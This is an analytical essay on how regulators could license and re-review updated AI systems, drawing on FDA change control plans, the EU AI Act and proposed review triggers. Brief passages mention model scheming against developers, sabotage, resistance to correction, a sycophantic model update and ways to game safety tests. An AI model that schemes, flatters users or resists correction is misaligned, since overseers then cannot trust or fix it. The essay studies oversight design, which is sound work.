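A locked algorithm gives the same answer every time it gets the same input, until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new patient data, so it might give a different result for the same scan in March than in January. Adaptive algorithms are the medical version of online learning. Cursor's Tab model falls between the two, since it learns from its users but stays fixed between releases.

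When the FDA took up the subject, the AI devices it had authorized were typically locked, according to *FDA's Steps Toward a New Review Framework for Medical Devices*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. Makers updated them at intervals, and an update that affected safety or effectiveness could need a new review. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, suggested that relying on such updates could delay the benefits of devices that learn, MedTech Dive reported. In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, which introduced the "predetermined change control plan", a description of future updates that the FDA would review in advance.

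Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. If a change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved, the maker doesn't have to file a new application for it. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024, more than five years after the discussion paper. It reissued the final guidance in August 2025.

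The guidance covers both updates that people release and updates that software installs by itself. The maker should state which kind it is planning, how often it expects to update the device, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own. The FDA says only that it will "consider" plans with automatic updates, and suggests that makers limit how much such updates can change.

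### What a plan contains

A plan starts with a list of the maker's intended updates, which the FDA calls the description of modifications. The list should be short, and each update should be specific enough to test, so a general promise to improve the model would not qualify. A maker might plan to reduce errors by retraining its model on data from more patients, to accept images from additional scanners, or to add the patient's age as an input.

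In the second part, the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test each update and release it to users. It also commits in advance to the measurements, the statistical tests and the scores an update must reach. The engineers who develop the model must not have access to the test data.

The FDA expects the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases and each update is allowed to lose up to 2 percentage points. After five updates it could detect only 80%, although every version was nearly as good as the one before. Researchers call this slow decline "bio-creep". Comparing the fifth update with the original would reveal the 10-point loss.

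The rule for accepting an update matters too. Developers often try many updates and pick the one that scores best on their validation data. That score is partly luck, so the chosen update tends to score lower on new data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this effect using conventional classifiers such as decision trees on dozens of datasets, including 12 clinical tasks. When the rule was to accept any update with a higher score, 12.5–25.6% of the accepted updates were equal to or worse than the old model on fresh data. Among updates with a measured gain of half a point or less, the share was 38–64%.

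Sunaryono's stricter rule is to choose an update using one part of the data, test it on another, and accept it only if the gain is clearly above a set minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. The models were far simpler than a language model, but a developer that ships frequent updates for tiny gains probably runs a similar risk.

In the last part of a plan, the impact assessment, the maker has to weigh the benefits and risks of each update alone and of all the updates combined, and consider how the updates would affect one another.

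### Limits on a plan, and updates that fail

A plan can't change what a device is for. The FDA also thinks it can rarely judge in advance whether a device would be safe for new conditions or new groups of patients, so most changes of that kind need a new application. The table gives four of the FDA's hypothetical examples.

| Device | Update the plan covers | Update that needs a new application |
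| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor that warns when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and still catches nearly as many emergencies | A claim that the retrained monitor can predict instability before it starts |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
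| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to detect more misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the maker changes the agreed way of establishing the right answers |

The ventilator example shows how strictly the FDA reads a plan. The retraining was on the approved list, but the maker could not follow the approved method, so it lost the exemption.

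In the plan, the maker commits to recording the failure and not releasing the update if it misses its required score. It may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to a cause outside the plan. Lowering the passing score would change the plan, which generally requires a new application. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

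The FDA leaves much of the checking to the maker. When a maker applies for a change that its plan doesn't cover, it has to summarize the updates it has already made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. No official examines each new version before it reaches patients, so the maker's test records and quality controls matter a great deal.

### Fibresolve's second version

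In 2024, the FDA authorized a program called Fibresolve together with its change control plan, and the program has already gone through an update under that plan. Fibresolve analyzes chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to distinguish this disease from more than 200 related ones.

The first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung measurement is missing, the program falls back on the first version.

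The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the program identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the program correctly rules out. The update had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, the same thresholds the original had to meet. It also had to show that it was not much worse than the first version:

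lower confidence limit of (new score − old score) > −10 percentage points

Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.7. Both lower limits are well above −10 percentage points, so the update passed.

The two versions disagreed about only 10 of the 300 patients, and the new version was right about eight and the old version about two. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. The plan required evidence that the update did no serious harm, which is a weaker requirement than evidence that it helped.

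On this group of patients, the fixed threshold was much stricter than the 10-point margin. The first version found 34 of the 83 patients with the disease, and a 10-point drop would mean finding about eight fewer. But to show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity was above 30%, an update had to find at least 33. A regulator that set only a margin, without a fixed minimum, would have allowed a considerably worse update.

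Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, and the company had validated the first version on these same 300 patients. The comparison is good evidence that the update preserved performance on those patients, but weaker evidence about how it would perform at new hospitals. The update also did not improve detection in patients with well-preserved lung function, where both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

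The case also shows that a plan can allow much more than retraining on new data. IMVARIA added a different kind of network and new types of input. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorized plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model. Fibresolve stayed within those limits because the new system still included the old network, its use did not change, and the company tested a fixed version.

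### How far makers have gone

The FDA had authorized fewer than 100 AI devices by 2018 and over 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *AEGIS*, an article on overseeing medical AI after approval, puts the total above 1,500 by June 2026. These counts don't separate devices with a change control plan from those without one, so they don't show how widely makers use the plans.

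According to *AEGIS*, medical devices on the market are generally locked, meaning they do not learn while in service, and even a change within an approved plan requires controlled validation. In the FDA's own examples, the maker likewise tests each update covered by a plan before releasing it. Makers have mainly used these plans to release new locked versions with less paperwork, so experience with them provides little evidence about Model A's online-learning offshoot.

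Problems that develop slowly are also easy to miss. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event. The FDA expects makers that have change plans to monitor their devices' performance as they release updates, and asks whether they have a procedure for returning to an earlier version.

### Planned changes in Europe, and learner plates in Britain

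Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act contains a similar exemption. Changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications, and so don't require a new conformity assessment, if the provider defined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This departed from Europe's existing rules for medical devices, which had no specific provisions for continuous learning. Under those rules, outside bodies certified AI in a fixed state and reviewed it again after a substantial change, as von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn explained in *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI* while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act.

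The European exemption is less precise than the American one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the advance description needs. In Europe, it might be enough for a provider to write that it will retrain its system every three months on data from new patients, while the FDA would also expect the training method, the tests and the scores an update must reach. The term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in European device law, so an update could be exempt under the AI Act and still need a review under the device rules.

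Britain is considering a different approach for models whose behavior is hard to predict. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent commission in 2025. The commission published its recommendations, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on September 10. It wants new AI models to start with the equivalent of "L-plates", the signs that learner drivers in Britain put on their cars. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a model would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would get fuller authorization once it had proved safe and effective in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use.

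HTN reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that the early stage could take place at hospitals and other healthcare providers that can show they are ready to use AI safely. The commission also wants the MHRA to be able to authorize changes in advance, and the law firm Mills & Reeve reports that draft British device rules require change control plans. But the commission warns that as devices become more adaptive, identifying their changes before the devices reach the market will become increasingly impractical. This limits the FDA's approach, which works only for updates that a maker can describe beforehand.

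Even with L-plates, a regulator would have to decide whether an update sends a model back to the supervised stage. If every update did, Model A would almost never leave that stage, because its developer releases one every seven or eight days. If no update did, full authorization would have the same weakness as any other one-time license. The commission's proposals are still only advice, to which the government has promised a formal response.

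### What would work for general-purpose models

Much of the FDA's method could apply to Model A. The developer could submit one plan for its 12 refreshes that fixes the training methods, tests and passing scores in advance. The regulator would then do one review instead of 12, as long as every refresh passed. Comparing each refresh with the approved baseline as well as the previous version would reveal gradual drift.

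Deciding what the plan should cover is harder. Fibresolve performs one task, and doctors had surgical tissue from 94.7% of the patients to help establish the right diagnosis. A general-purpose model might write software for one person and advise another about a divorce. No single error rate covers all the work such a model does, and much of that work has no agreed right answer.

The FDA's restriction on new uses would be particularly difficult to copy for language models. In the X-ray example, the maker deliberately trained the software to detect collapsed lungs, but a language model can gain new skills from a routine refresh without anyone intending it. If every new skill required an application, hardly any refresh could go ahead under the plan, but if none did, the plan would allow the changes that most worry regulators.

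Leaving a new skill out of the product description wouldn't help either. The maker of the patient monitor must submit a new application before it can claim that the device predicts instability. Until then, the hospital can keep using the monitor for its approved purpose. But a chatbot's users can try to use any skill it has, whether or not the developer advertises it.

A plan for a general-purpose model would also need maximum scores. Fibresolve's plan sets minimums because the danger is that an update will misdiagnose more people. For Model A, officials would also worry that a refresh had become too good at planning cyberattacks, and such a refresh could fail even if it improved on every ordinary measure of quality.

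It therefore seems more practical to write such a plan around specific hazards than around intended uses. Model A's developer could commit to keeping each refresh within a set distance of the approved baseline on tests of hacking and biological-weapons knowledge, and to ensuring it refuses dangerous requests at least as reliably as the baseline does. Statistical certificates could help show that an update stayed within its declared scope. The plan would cover only the hazards that someone had thought to measure, so OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users could have met its requirements.

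An approved update can also cause problems outside the product it changes. In Schnurr's hospital example, a change control plan covers the retraining that disrupts the ward's alarms. The ward system sets tighter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to reduce false alarms. Suppose the old scoring system put an elderly patient's risk of serious complications at 12% and the retrained one puts it at 8%. If the ward system treats anyone above 10% as high-risk, this patient now gets the looser thresholds. The new score may well be more accurate, but the ward system's maker chose its cut-off using the old scores.

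The FDA's guidance partly covers this problem. It suggests that makers ask whether their software needs testing together with other equipment, for example because its output affects that equipment. A maker can do such tests with equipment it knows about, but Model A's developer can't know how every business that builds on the model uses its answers. The businesses would have to do most of that testing themselves, and they can do it only if the developer announces each refresh and keeps the old version running while they test the new one.

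## Which changes should reopen a license

A regulator should reopen a license when one of the reasons for granting it no longer holds. This could happen because the developer has retrained the model, a customer has connected it to new tools, or an incident has shown that the original tests were wrong. The size of a change doesn't determine whether those reasons still hold. An update could reword half of a model's answers without affecting any of them, but switching off a single filter can remove the main protection against misuse even though the weights stay the same.

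### The argument behind the approval

Engineers set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the regulator approved Model A because of five findings:

- With expert prompting, it solved 10% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the regulator accepts anything up to 20%.
- Biologists judged that it gave a novice little help with biological weapons.
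- It refused 97% of dangerous requests in a standard test.
- A separate filter blocked most of the dangerous answers it did give.
- It could only write text, so a person had to carry out anything it suggested.

A change matters to the license if it could make one of these statements false. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists a similar test among the ways to decide which modified models to regulate. Under that test, a company that modified someone else's model would come under the rules if the conditions behind the original safety case no longer held.

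As under the EU code, the developer should say in advance what would invalidate its safety argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends this for Google DeepMind's case that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which the company was also working to build. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behavior would make it invalid, and to justify how long it would remain valid.

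A regulator can reopen a license without repeating the whole review. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a system, but need new evidence about a model's outputs when the model changes materially. If Model A's developer removes the filter, the hacking results remain valid because the weights are the same. The regulator only has to decide whether the model's own refusals give enough protection.

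*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a comparable rule for AI that American government agencies use. An agency would have to give notice when an update significantly changed outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. For example, retraining might cause a model that relied heavily on people's work history to rely on medical evidence instead. Its accuracy might stay the same, but the agency would in effect be applying a different rule.

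### Eight possible triggers

Williams and colleagues want a criterion that tracks risk well, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't cover too many harmless cases. No trigger in the table meets all four standards.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | How a developer could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in a dangerous capability | New hacking or weapons skills, whatever their cause | Skills nobody tests for | High, because experts must test each version | Test with weak prompts or few tools |
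| Shift in propensity | Less refusal or honesty, more sabotage or resistance to correction | Behavior that appears only in untested situations | High, because it takes many trials | Train on the test's own scenarios |
| Weaker safeguards | Removed filters, looser access limits | Harms the safeguards never covered | Low for a removal, higher for a subtle weakening | Present a loosening as a fix for false alarms |
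| New tools, autonomy or users | A familiar model with more power to act | Changes inside the weights | Low | Get one very general tool approved |
| Training compute | Large training runs, before they start | Cheap fine-tuning, new prompts and tools | Very low | Stop just below the line or split the run |
| Type of training data | Training on weapons-related material, before it starts | Harm from innocent-looking data | Moderate, because someone must classify the data | Relabel or paraphrase the data |
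| Elapsed time | Slow drift, outdated tests | Sudden changes between reviews | Predictable | Release the riskiest update just after a review |
| Serious incident | Failures that every test missed | Harm that hasn't happened yet | Low until something goes wrong | Fail to report it or blame the user |

Capability is usually the best of these signs of danger, but nobody can measure it until the new version exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a company's promise to reassess later versions that show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. By the time the company notices a jump, it may be too large for the planned safeguards. A partial remedy is to set an alert level well below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind assumed that if Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach the alert level, no model the company developed before the next regular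 round of testing would reach the dangerous level. That assumption is reasonable only if progress between rounds is smaller than the gap between the two levels.

Propensity is harder to judge because there is often no obvious danger level. The EU's definition of a substantial modification contains no number. Ciaperoni and colleagues measured an 18-point drop in urgent-care recommendations after harmful fine-tuning, and whether even that drop counts as substantial would be a legal judgment. For refusal and honesty, a regulator can limit how far a new version falls below the approved one. Sabotage and resistance to correction probably need limits close to zero. A model that resists correction could make it harder for the developer to undo a bad update, and most other remedies depend on being able to do that.

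Williams and colleagues consider changes to safety features easy to detect and a relatively good sign of some risks, but these changes don't show how much protection users have lost. A filter can also become weaker even if nobody changes it. If engineers tuned it on the approved baseline's answers, it may miss dangerous answers that a refreshed model phrases differently.

New tools can allow a model that could only give bad advice to take harmful actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent choosing from a documented list of tools has not undergone a substantial modification, but that nobody can measure such modifications without first defining what may change while the system runs. A list of tools can also allow more than it appears to, because a single entry such as "web browser" gives an agent access to most of the internet. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026)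 proposes that the weights of AI systems used in credit decisions stay frozen and that only the surrounding software change, in recorded and tested versions. Its simulation contained no actual model, so it provides little evidence about whether such a system would be safe.

Developers know a model's training compute and data before training starts, which is an advantage in a licensing trigger. But Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve finished models, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The type of data is a better warning sign for some hazards, though officials may be unable to tell weapons-related biology from ordinary biology. Changes in compute or data are therefore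 better reasons to test a model than to reopen its license.

A fixed calendar can trigger a review when nothing has happened. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) didn't agree on how often experts should update their estimates of AI risk. They generally agreed that if updates follow only fixed dates, they come too late when things change fast and waste effort when they don't. They preferred updates prompted by events such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption.

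An incident can justify a review even if the model hasn't changed, as with the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's shutdown. But the regulator should first check whether the incident disproves one of the findings behind the approval.

Newer proposals combine several triggers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes separate sets for capability, drift in behavior and changed components. It points out that existing rules focus on the model, although many changes happen around it, such as a change in which model receives a request. A component trigger is useful because a developer knows immediately that it has replaced a filter, but may need weeks of testing to discover a shift in behavior.

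Schnurr sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organization, which is easy to forget. If Model A's developer disbanded the team that investigates suspicious accounts, the model's files and filters would stay the same, but the case for the license could be considerably weaker.

### Updates that users don't understand

Some updates leave the approval sound but make the product more dangerous for people who rely on their experience of the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine this problem in *Update Opacity*. Update opacity occurs when expert users can't tell why the current version answers the same input differently from the previous one.

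In one hypothetical example, a program advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist center, or wait and monitor. After eight months, the maker retrains it because the hospitals' scanners have new software. Overall accuracy rises slightly and the program still meets every condition of its approval, but it now handles some elderly patients differently. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know this follows its advice to monitor a patient who should have gone to the specialist center, and the patient gets worse. The maker can show that the program stayed within its approved limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

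Announcing every update would not have helped much, because busy doctors would soon stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that the maker track several measures of the system's behavior and disclose an update when

distance between the measures at deployment and the measures now > ε

where ε is a threshold that depends on the use. The simplest distance is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their direction. If Model A's refusal rate fell from 97% to 95% and its accuracy on medical questions rose from 80% to 84%, the distance would be 2 + 4 = 6 points. With ε set at 5, the developer would have to tell users, although neither change breaches the license. The improvement counts too, since users have to adjust to it.

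The disclosure should be short and appear where people work. In the stroke example, doctors see a banner saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and auditors get a fuller record. Ferrario and Hatherley offer no general method for choosing ε and have not tested whether such notices change how people use a system. But their rule gives regulators a useful option for updates that people should know about but that don't need a review.

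### Fixed numbers or judgment

Developers have good reasons to prefer a fixed numerical threshold. A company planning a release wants to know whether it needs a review, and two officials could easily disagree about whether a safety argument "still holds". Hacker and Holweg acknowledge in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that showing a model's risks are unchanged requires case-by-case statistical testing, which is onerous for a company that has only fine-tuned someone else's model. A compute threshold is clear, takes little work to apply and is easier to enforce. An uncertain rule could lead cautious companies to request reviews they don't need and bolder ones to persuade themselves that nothing material has changed.

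A precise threshold can measure the wrong thing. Hacker and Holweg reject any threshold based only on the amount of data or the number of weights changed, because a very small fine-tune can make a model misbehave. They would keep the EU's one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured search for major new risks. A company that fell below the threshold but found such a risk would still take on a provider's duties. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually pass, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would probably not. A compute threshold can't distinguish the two because neither involves any training.

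Williams and colleagues sketch a similar hybrid for companies that modify a regulated model. A company would come under the rules if it knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or if it had any other reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer or much better performance on tasks relevant to a serious hazard. They admit that the second condition leaves the judgment to the company.

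Schnurr wants numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and don't count, but warns that rigid criteria may quickly become outdated. He points to draft advice under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, as a model for such guidance. Under that draft, makers should consider whether a software update creates new ways to attack the product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

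The regulator can avoid much of this disagreement by attaching numerical limits to the findings in the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, to link performance indicators to individual claims and set thresholds that trigger an alert. Model A's license could require a review if the model solves more than 20% of the hacking tasks or refuses fewer than 92% of dangerous requests, so the developer would know both limits before training anything.

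The regulator would still need the power to reopen the license when the numbers look fine but the underlying finding is false. For example, the hacking test might not include a new kind of attack. This power leaves developers with some uncertainty, but without it, a license could stay in force even when everyone knew it was unjustified.

### Twelve small losses

A limit on change also needs a fixed starting point, as in the FDA's comparisons with the original device. Suppose the license lets each refresh of Model A refuse up to 1 percentage point fewer dangerous requests than the previous version. The lowest permitted refusal rate after n refreshes is then

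97% − n × 1 percentage point

After 12 refreshes, Model A's refusal rate is 85%, although no single refresh has broken the rule. The model would now comply with 15% of the dangerous requests in the test, five times as many as when the regulator approved it. If the refusal rate had to stay within 5 points of the approved 97%, the sixth refresh, at 91%, would be the first to fail.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated such bio-creep in a diagnostic program. An update could lose up to 5 points of sensitivity or specificity as long as it improved the other. The simulated maker alternated between updates that lost 2.5 points of sensitivity and gained 1.25 of specificity, and updates that did the reverse. Each pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 12 updates would lower both by 7.5. When the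 simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, the final program was significantly worse than the original on both measures.

Comparing updates only with the original version can allow later improvements to be lost. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. This policy performed about as badly as approving everything, because after the early gains an update could be much worse than the one before it and still compare well with the original. Feng and colleagues' own policies require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. For a safety license, the original version matters most, since it is the one the regulator judged safe enough. But later versions also matter if someone has come to rely on them. If the developer relaxed Model A's filter because the fifth refresh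 was better at refusing, a return to the original refusal rate would leave users less safe than before.

The baseline can also drift, because each later version that passes a full review becomes the new approved baseline. If each review allowed a loss of 5 points, four reviews could lower Model A's refusal rate from 97% to 77%. The license therefore also needs an absolute minimum, like the fixed scores in Fibresolve's change control plan.

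Old scores can become misleading as conditions change. Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same, while *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder case in which they change. Chatbots face a similar problem when attackers invent new techniques. A refusal rate from January and one from June are comparable only if the developer runs both versions on the same test.

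### Split changes and needless reviews

A developer could also try to avoid a review by dividing one large change into several small ones. Suppose Model A's license reopens when further training uses more than 3% of the original computation. A developer that wanted to use 6% could release six refreshes of 1% each. The regulator can prevent this by adding up all the training since the approved baseline, so the fourth refresh would reopen the license. Tests that compare the model with the baseline are harder to evade this way, because the score depends on the final model and not on the number of steps taken to produce it.

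A change split among several companies is harder to deal with. The developer might make Model A better at finding software flaws while keeping it below the 20% limit. A customer might then let it run code, and another firm might build a service on top that works for days without supervision. Each company could honestly call its own change minor. Hacker and Holweg approve of a proposal in the European Commission's 2025 consultation that would have counted the original training and the modification together when deciding whether a model crossed the 10^25 threshold. That addresses split training but not tools or supervision, so someone also has to test the combination that people use.

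Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he would weigh this against the extra burden on companies. This is probably the best use of an elapsed-time trigger, because the check doesn't depend on anyone noticing which update made the total change substantial.

Repeated attempts create another loophole. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 12 such versions passes is

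1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

assuming that the results are independent. A developer should therefore have to report the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

Regulators can also make the opposite mistake and reopen a license because a model has improved. Schnurr points out that the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on whether the change raises or lowers the risk. If Model A's developer found a hole in its filter, a rule requiring prior review of every changed safeguard would delay the fix until the review ended. Schnurr warns that reading the definition too broadly could discourage companies from improving their systems.

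Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as insubstantial if it improved several kinds of risk and worsened only one, as long as the improved ones mattered most for the system's purpose. This seems too generous for a license meant to prevent catastrophes. An updated model might discriminate less and invent fewer facts, yet give much better help with making a pathogen. Each serious hazard needs its own limit, and improvement on one shouldn't make up for a decline on another. The limits can apply in only one direction, so that Model A's license reopens if its refusal rate falls below 92% but not if it rises to 99%.

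### Log, notify or review again

The three-tier scheme below combines these proposals. No regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are illustrative. It resembles how some regulators already treat changes to drugs and aircraft, as Williams and colleagues describe. In Britain and the EU, a drug maker can notify regulators of a minor manufacturing change but needs approval before making one that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. Aviation authorities also separate minor changes from major ones, and may require a new certificate for an extensive redesign. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests a similar division for robots, with targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation when a robot gains more physical power to act.

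For Model A, the tiers would work as follows:

- Log: Every finding behind the approval still holds, and the relevant scores are within 2 points of the approved baseline. The developer releases the change and records what it did and which tests it ran.
- Notify: A score has moved by more than 2 points but is still within the license's limits, or the developer has replaced a safeguard with one that is at least as strong. The developer can release the change at once but must tell the regulator and affected customers the same day.
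- Review again: A finding no longer holds, or the developer can't show that it does. The new version waits while the regulator re-examines the affected findings. If the problem is in a version already in use, the regulator can restrict it in the meantime.

If each refresh lowered the refusal rate by 1 point, the developer would log the first two, notify the regulator of the next three, and hold the sixth for review. The developer initially chooses each change's tier and has an incentive to choose the lowest. Inspectors would therefore have to repeat the tests on a random sample of logged changes, and doubtful cases should move up a tier.

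The table applies the scheme to five changes. The monthly refresh is assumed to combine about four weekly refreshes into one release.

| Change to Model A | What the developer knows | Tier | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantized copy (8-bit) | All scores are within 1 point of the baseline | Log | Review again if the approval relied on unlearning and the copy recovers the lost knowledge |
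| Monthly refresh | It refuses 94% of dangerous requests and solves 13% of the hacking tasks | Notify | Review again if it refuses fewer than 92% or solves more than 20% |
| Access to a browser and a command line | The approval assumed that the model could only write text | Review again | Log if the approval had already covered these tools |
| Customer fine-tune on biology data | Nobody has measured its effect on weapons knowledge | Review again | Notify if tests find no more help with weapons and no loss of refusals |
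| Removed filter | The weights are identical, but one finding is now false | Review again | Notify if a replacement blocks at least as many dangerous answers |

The three reviews would differ greatly in size. For the removed filter, testers would repeat only the attacks on Model A's safeguards. The new tools would need a broader review. A model that can run commands might solve hacking tasks that it could previously only describe, so the 10% result would no longer be reliable.

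The biology fine-tune is the hardest to classify. A customer training Model A on papers about vaccine design may have a legitimate purpose, and most such variants would probably be harmless. The type of data still justifies testing the variant before anyone uses it, and the regulator should use the results to decide whether it needs to do more. If the developer trains and hosts the adapter, it can run those tests itself and spare a small customer most of the cost.

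## Testing a new version against the approved one

Sorting changes into tiers depends on measurements. If Model A's developer logs a refresh because the refusal rate has fallen by only 1 point, it is claiming a level of precision that takes thousands of trials to reach. A full evaluation of every refresh would remove much of the doubt, but each one would need experts, a lot of computing power and often weeks of work.

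A routine that takes less work has four steps. The developer works out which results from the approved baseline still apply to the new version, then runs a quick screen for large changes. If the screen finds none, the developer runs a regression test, in which both versions answer the same prompts and the new one must not do worse by more than the license allows. If the screen finds a large change or the new version fails the regression test, testers repeat the full evaluation of the affected finding, including expert prompting and attacks on the safeguards.

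### Which old results still apply

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives a checklist of five items for describing a test result: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered. An old result carries over to a new claim only if all five items match, or if separate evidence shows that any difference is harmless. A shared product name is not such evidence. The table applies the checklist to Model A.

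| Change | What no longer matches | What testers can keep | What they must measure again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refresh | Object | Questions, scoring rules, the filter's results on a fixed set of texts | The new version's answers, and whether the filter catches the dangerous ones |
| Access to a browser | Conditions | Results for the model without tools | Any finding that better information or the power to act could change |
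| Launch in a new language | Population | Results in the old languages | Refusals and filter performance in the new language |
| Stricter scoring of a weapons test | Outcome | Recorded answers, which experts can score again | Skills that the old questions never covered |
| Six months of new jailbreaks | Period | Capability scores, if the weights and test conditions are the same | Attacks on the safeguards |

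When related versions of a model all pass the same test, their results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. Suppose the baseline and four refreshes of Model A all passed the same weapons test. The five results are not independent, because the versions share a pretraining run and answered the same questions. If the questions missed an important skill, all five versions could have passed despite having it.

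Combining two accurate test results can also give a wrong answer. Suppose Model A refuses 97% of dangerous requests and its filter blocks 90% of the dangerous answers that remain. Users then receive a dangerous answer to 3% × 10% = 0.3% of dangerous requests. After a refresh, the model still refuses 97%, but its remaining failures are subtler and the filter blocks only half of them. The share rises to 1.5%, five times as high, although neither the refusal rate nor the filter has changed. The developer would have to test the model and filter together to notice the increase.

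Evidence about a new version can sometimes come from a stronger model instead of an earlier version. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, because its Opus and Mythos models were more capable. If a stronger model has already passed a test of dangerous skills, a weaker one probably will too. That reasoning doesn't extend to propensities, or how a model tends to behave. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

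### How many trials a test needs

A screen should be quick enough to run on every version. Usama and Qadir tested one that needs no human grading. They ran the old and new models on questions the developer already held and counted how often the probabilities had shifted enough that the answer could change. In 99 of their variants, fewer than 10% of questions showed a shift that large. On separate questions, 93 of those 99 variants changed fewer than 5% of answers outside the update's intended area. The screen is a good way to decide which versions need more testing, but it can't replace that testing.

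For a regression test, the developer has to decide how small a change it needs to detect. Let p be the old rate of harmful responses and q the new one. A standard approximation is

trials per version ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The test is one-sided, meaning it looks only for a rise. The figure 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real rise from p to q. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,800 trials of each version.

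| Change to detect | Trials per version |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals fall from 97% to 92% | 250 |
| Refusals fall from 97% to 95% | 1,200 |
| Refusals fall from 97% to 96% | 4,200 |
| Harmful responses rise from 1% to 2% | 1,800 |
| Harmful responses rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 18,500 |

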